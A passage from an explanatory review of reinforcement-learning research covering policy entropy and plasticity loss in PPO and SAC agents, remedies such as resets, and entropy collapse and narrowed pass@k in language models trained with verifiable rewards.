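### The spread of a policy's actions

In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue that the ant struggled largely because its policy narrowed. The ant's network outputs an average force for each joint, and PPO draws the actual force from a bell curve around that average. The curve's standard deviation, $\sigma$, determines how much the ant explores, and it tends to shrink during training.

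When $\sigma$ is small, even a slight deviation from the average action can produce a large gradient. The gradient contains the deviation divided by $\sigma^2$, and a typical deviation is about as large as $\sigma$, so the gradient grows roughly as $1/\sigma$. Grieco and colleagues prove a bound of this kind for PPO under fairly mild conditions. They also show that the sharpness of the training objective, meaning how quickly its slope changes, grows roughly as $1/\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about ten times as large and the objective about a hundred times as sharp, so an update that used to be safe can overshoot badly. A nearly fixed policy with continuous actions can therefore become unstable, whereas the one in the two-action example learned too slowly.

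Grieco and colleagues then repeated the ant experiment with changing friction and recorded $\sigma$. The methods that prevented the collapse also kept $\sigma$ larger. To find out whether this mattered, they imposed the $\sigma$ values from agents with L2 regularization on ordinary PPO agents, which had no penalty on their weights. These agents did about as well as the regularized ones. When they turned off the randomness in the finished policies, agents with continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than either group. Dohare and colleagues had found that agents with continual backpropagation did better than agents with L2 regularization alone.

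This is strong evidence that $\sigma$ matters in that benchmark. Grieco and colleagues write that $\sigma$ alone can fully explain why many existing remedies work, but it can't explain the results of the image experiments, which involve no policy and no $\sigma$.

It is also unclear how a larger $\sigma$ helps, because it affects both obstacles by making updates more stable and giving the agent more varied experience. In one test, Grieco and colleagues let $\sigma$ shrink as usual but reduced the size of the updates in proportion to $\sigma^2$. The collapse disappeared, but the agents' reward stalled at slightly above 2,000, about half the reward achieved with the better methods. The shortfall could be due to too little exploration or to the very small updates.

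The same ambiguity affects their experiment with a robot arm. They trained a simulated arm to reach target positions, locked its first joint and continued training. Agents whose $\sigma$ they reset to its initial value adapted much faster than agents without the reset, even those with an entropy bonus. On a real arm, the policy trained with the reset averaged 0.045 over 50 targets and the others about −0.01, on a measure that combines position and angle errors. This comparison used only one trained policy per method.

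### Which explanation fits the primacy bias

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that loss of plasticity could cause the primacy bias, and *AltNet* (2025) treats the two as aspects of the same phenomenon. But *AltNet* also describes the precise cause of plasticity loss as unknown, and Grieco and colleagues note counter-examples to many of the proposed causes. Researchers are still proposing new explanations, including a unified theory for reinforcement learning in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026), which also offers a remedy called Sample Weight Decay.

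Another explanation is that the value estimates go wrong early. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports that Hussing and colleagues (2024) attributed the primacy bias to estimates that grow out of control because the first data cover too few actions. Q-learning and related methods train on their own estimates, so such errors can cause further errors.

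Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity directly while SAC agents learned three simulated movement tasks with noisy observations or actions. They copied a network's current outputs, shifted each by a random amount, and trained the network briefly to match the shifted values. Plasticity is the share of the initial error that this training removes:

$$\text{plasticity}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}$$

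For example, if the error falls from 0.5 to 0.1, plasticity is 0.8. The test requires no new behaviour from the agent, so it can detect that a network learns poorly even when the agent's experience is also poor.

Plasticity fell most in the early stages of training. Resets improved performance on the two harder tasks but not on the easiest, and they helped more as the observations became noisier. In the most difficult settings, however, runaway value estimates did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity. These results come from five training runs per setting, and Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test directly whether the loss of plasticity made noise more harmful. Still, the results suggest that both explanations are partly right and that how much each matters depends on the task.

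Third, Suau and colleagues hypothesize that policy confounding by the early random policy is one of the causes. For example, a robot that moves at random is nearly always on the floor, so its network might learn to ignore readings that matter only when it is upright. Suau and colleagues suggest that the resulting representations are rigid and hard to recover from. Nobody appears to have tested this since.

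The hypothesis leaves part of the primacy bias unexplained. Policy confounding can explain why a network learns the wrong thing at first, but Nikishin and colleagues' failing agents had data from which a fresh network could learn the right thing, so something else must have stopped the old network from using that data. Policy confounding isn't needed to explain the experiment with 100 data points, since almost any input can match the reward by chance in so small a sample.

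A test would have to separate correlations that the policy creates from those that arise by chance. More data from the same random policy would weaken only the chance correlations, so an experimenter could increase the amount of early data while keeping the number of updates the same. If the later harm disappeared, chance correlations would be the more likely cause.

A more decisive experiment would use a task like Key2Door, where the experimenter knows which fact the agent needs. Two groups of agents would train for the same time on the same amount of early data. In the first group's data, the early policy would make the agent's location a reliable sign of whether it had the key. For the second group, the experimenter would vary the starting positions to break that link. Both groups would then train on the same varied data. If only the first group continued to ignore the key, policy confounding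 would have caused lasting damage.

Bordne and Biedenkapp's measure could then help to show whether the network had lost plasticity in general, in which case it would also be slow to match the randomly shifted outputs. If it matched them easily but still ignored the key, the problem would be narrower.

### Matching the remedy to the obstacle

Two of the experiments suggest how to tell the obstacles apart. Nikishin and colleagues gave an old agent's data to a fresh network, and Prasad made the old network gather new data.

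| What is wrong | Fresh network, old data | Old network, new data |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lacks the relevant experience | Still fails | Improves |
| The network cannot learn from its experience | Improves | Still fails |

If neither change helps, the agent may face both obstacles, and the experimenter would have to try the two changes together.

More exploration is the right remedy only when an agent lacks the experience it needs. It would have done little for the robot that trained 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, because that robot later had almost a million new steps to learn from. The pole-swinging agent didn't lack exploration either, since it had already reached its goal many times.

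A reset does not supply missing experience. If the coffee robot's buffer contains only errands through the corridor, a new network trained on it learns no more about checking the order in the printer room than the old one did. A full reset may help by accident, because a new policy acts almost at random for a while and may wander into the printer room with a coffee order. But SAC agents regained their old performance within a few thousand steps, which leaves little time for this to happen. If the reward has changed, the new network can also learn the outdated reward from the old buffer.

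Resets of this kind also need a replay buffer. PPO has none, so a PPO agent whose whole network is reset has to relearn everything. L2 regularization, continual backpropagation and a reset of $\sigma$ alone suit PPO better because they preserve most of what the agent has learned.

Even with a buffer, performance drops briefly after each reset, which could be dangerous for a robot at work. Nikishin and colleagues suggest training the new network for a while before it acts, or mixing its actions with those of the old one. Another method, Reset Deep Ensembles, keeps several networks and resets them one at a time, so the others keep what they learned.

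## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach mathematical reasoning to a language model with a trillion weights. Language models trained this way show two behaviors that resemble habits. Their answers become less varied during training, and they sometimes solve the familiar version of a problem when the question asks for something else. It is much less clear whether the loss of variety causes these mistakes.

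### Tokens as actions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns to predict the next token from a large body of text, which produces the base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model then writes several answers to each training problem and a program checks them. A correct answer typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.

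The state is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, 2026). A trajectory is a complete response, including any reasoning before the final answer.

Many of the studies use GRPO, a variant of PPO that does not need a value network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer.

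Training language models by reinforcement learning differs from training agents in the grid worlds in ways that could make habits less likely. The state contains the whole history, so the model, unlike the T-Maze agent, does not have to remember a fact it can no longer see. The prompts also stay varied until training ends, although the range of answers to each prompt narrows.

### Falling entropy

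The policy's entropy at one token is:

$$H(s)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 if one of them has a probability of 99%. Policy entropy is the average of this value over all the tokens in the model's answers.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that entropy dropped sharply early in training whenever they did nothing to prevent it. They trained 11 models from four families, according to Leon Ericsson's summary of the paper (2025). After 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. Cui and colleagues fitted a formula to the relation between entropy $H$ and test performance $R$, with constants $a$ and $b$:

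$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

Under this formula, performance can't rise above $b-a$, its value at zero entropy. The two averages fit the formula but are only weak evidence that the relationship is exponential. If entropy starts between 0.1 and 0.6 and falls to zero, the formula predicts that 74% to 79% of the gain comes in the first 73% of the fall, compared with 73% for a straight line.

Entropy falls because training mostly rewards what the model was already likely to write. To a first approximation, an update that changes the network's preference for token $a$ by $\Delta z_a$ changes the entropy by:

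$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log \pi(a\mid s),\,\Delta z_a\big)$$

The covariance is positive, and entropy falls, when the update favours tokens that were already likely. Rewarding a good but rare token raises entropy. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly traces the collapse in entropy primarily to tokens with positive advantages. Once the model almost always picks the same token, it seldom samples the alternatives that could correct it.

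Cui and colleagues then limited updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to their training code, gives the results. One version of the method kept entropy more than ten times higher than ordinary GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. On the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, it raised the score of a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 21.8% to 36.8%. That model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 52.2%, but a 7-billion-weight model's average rose only from 38.6% to 40.6%. The ceiling in the formula therefore describes ordinary training runs, and changing the method can raise it.

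Keeping entropy high does not by itself keep performance improving. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher, a common remedy that lets the probabilities of rare tokens increase more, prevents entropy collapse but not a later stall in performance. Too much randomness can also obscure the learning signal.

Tang and colleagues tested a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and an earlier copy of it, using a smaller model with 104 billion weights. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. But in that run, a numerical mismatch between the program that generated the answers and the program that trained the network also grew without limit, so the loss of entropy may not have caused the crash.

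There is less evidence about agents that use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run of a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. In a choice between two tokens, that drop would mean the less likely token's probability fell from about 4.6% to 1.3%.

### Fewer problems within reach

Low entropy need not be a fault, since a model that has learned the right answer should rarely give another. To find out whether training also costs the model something, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, allowed models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, the expected value is:

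$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, rises from 5% to 45%, but pass@128 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and in a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the base models solved more on every mathematics benchmark when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts. Coding and visual problems gave similar results. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts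 (pass@256) fell.

With so many attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one answer contained sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain correct answers in coding, where an answer has to pass every test.

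Lower entropy explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's choices more random, until its entropy matched the base model's, it did slightly better with many attempts but still worse than the base model. Randomness added after training may not bring back a line of reasoning that training has made very unlikely. Adding a Kullback–Leibler penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, although a similar penalty had preserved entropy for Tang and colleagues. A method that keeps a model's wording varied may therefore not keep rare solutions available.

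Yue and colleagues also conclude that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, but their evidence for this is weaker. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved nearly all of the problems that the trained model solved, but not every one. They also checked how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's answers, but only for two problems.

### Whether training also adds abilities

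Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged training, as evidence for behaviours that the base model does not produce even under extensive sampling. The 2026 paper adds that the dispute is hard to settle because a behaviour that appears new after training may have been absent from the base model or merely rare.

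*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can solve new problems without learning any new steps. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 60% of the time. It then completes the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so the chance of any success in 256 attempts is less than 1%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model succeeds on 12% of attempts. Measured by pass@256, this is a new ability, although the base model could already do every step.

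In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. The model learned, mostly early in training, to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when a model has learned to solve new problems.

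Chen and colleagues blame continued training on problems that the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem on one attempt in eight, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, so further training on that problem can't improve its pass@256 score but still makes its answers less varied. When they trained only on problems that the model had just failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

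This result qualifies the argument in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) that problems with no correct attempt give the model no successful reasoning to reinforce. In GRPO, such problems have no effect because every reward equals the group's average. Chen and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the average, so training made the failed approaches less likely and left more probability for others.

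Their full method, which concentrates on problems with few or no successes, raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of three problems out of 30. On two larger benchmarks, it only kept pass@256 at about the base model's level, whereas ordinary training with REINFORCE lowered it by 8.5 and 9.8 points. The evidence that the method avoids losses is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about another method, which can preserve solutions to problems the base model solves only occasionally. Adding new solutions requires something else, such as learning from a stronger model.

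Chance can also inflate the count of newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem on 0.2% of attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and it has a 40% chance of succeeding in a second round of 256 without any training. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) offers a benchmark made up only of problems that base models fail to solve in a realistic number of attempts. A fair test on such problems would also give the base model a second round.

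Tang and colleagues report that their trillion-weight model went through a phase of discovery, which extended the range of problems it could solve, and then a longer phase of sharpening within that range. This agrees with the early gains that Chen and colleagues saw. The losses Chen and colleagues saw later are harder to reconcile with ProRL's case for longer training, but they may have come from training repeatedly on one small set of problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) suggests that the reward matters as well. In its artificial programming tasks, rewarding partial progress before requiring a fully correct program was crucial for learning new procedures.

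### Familiar problems with altered conditions

A narrower range of answers would matter more if it made a model disregard the prompt. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tested for this with 164 questions that resemble well-known ones but have a changed condition. One adapts the puzzle in which breeding rabbits multiply according to the Fibonacci sequence, but makes the rabbits permanently infertile. A reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the sequence anyway.

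On the altered puzzles, Qwen3-32B got 67.7% right with its reasoning mode off and 37.2% with it on. Both figures come from the same network, so they show the effect of long reasoning, not a change from before to after reinforcement learning. They also show that the network could still use the altered condition. When Jang and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short on altered AIME problems, its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, though on the original problems it fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. But on another altered set, OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 26.5% to 38.5% when it reasoned more.

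The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is a test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against five models that other researchers had trained with different kinds of reinforcement learning. All five did worse than the Instruct model on the altered AIME problems. On altered problems from MATH500, a general mathematics benchmark, two did better and three did worse, though many of the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

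Even these comparisons may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Jang and colleagues describe one of the five models, Open-Reasoner-Zero, as a further-trained version of the Instruct model, but according to the title of its own paper, training started from the base model. The Instruct model was separately trained to follow instructions, which could explain why it is more responsive to an unusual condition.

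Jang and colleagues prefer a different score, which counts only attempts where the model seems to have understood the question. On the altered MATH500 problems, Open-Reasoner-Zero did worse than the Instruct model on this score (50.9% against 55.6%) but better in plain accuracy (40.5% against 38.0%). Another language model judges understanding by checking whether the first 15 paragraphs of the answer contain anything similar to the correct solution. A short answer may fit entirely within those paragraphs, so a wrong one is more likely to count as a misunderstanding and be excluded from the score. That would favour models that write short answers.

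Some answers in the key are also wrong. One sample problem is to find every $x$ that satisfies $(x^2+2x+1)/(x^2-1)=2$. The published answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would lose the point. Another is to find the least value of a sum that has no least value. The puzzle results are clear enough to show that several reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025 could be rigid. They don't establish that reinforcement learning caused the rigidity, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which part of the training is responsible.

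### What would count as policy confounding

The rabbit puzzle is a poor candidate for policy confounding. Rabbits and the Fibonacci sequence appear together in the text the model learned from, regardless of the answers it later gives. Reinforcement learning on ordinary problems may strengthen the association because none of them is a counterexample, but the cue still comes from the data, as the coin's position did in CoinRun.

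For policy confounding, as Suau and colleagues define it, the model's own behaviour must make the cue reliable. This could happen when a model relies on its earlier steps. As training makes those steps more accurate, the model gains less from checking them and might stop noticing errors in them. Researchers do not yet seem to have tested policy confounding in language-model agents.

An experimenter could adapt relay-evaluation to test for a habit in a coding agent that always runs its tests and repairs any failures before it submits a program. By the time this agent is ready to submit, its tests have nearly always passed, so it could learn to submit without using the last test report. The experimenter could give it two versions of another model's unfinished work, identical except that the last test report shows a failure in one. An agent with the habit would submit both versions.

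As with the humanoid robots, testing copies saved during training, starting with the base model, would show whether the agent once used the report and later stopped. If it did, training a second group of agents for just as long could show whether it stopped because its own work was reliable. The second group would sometimes take over programs with failing tests, so they would still need the report.
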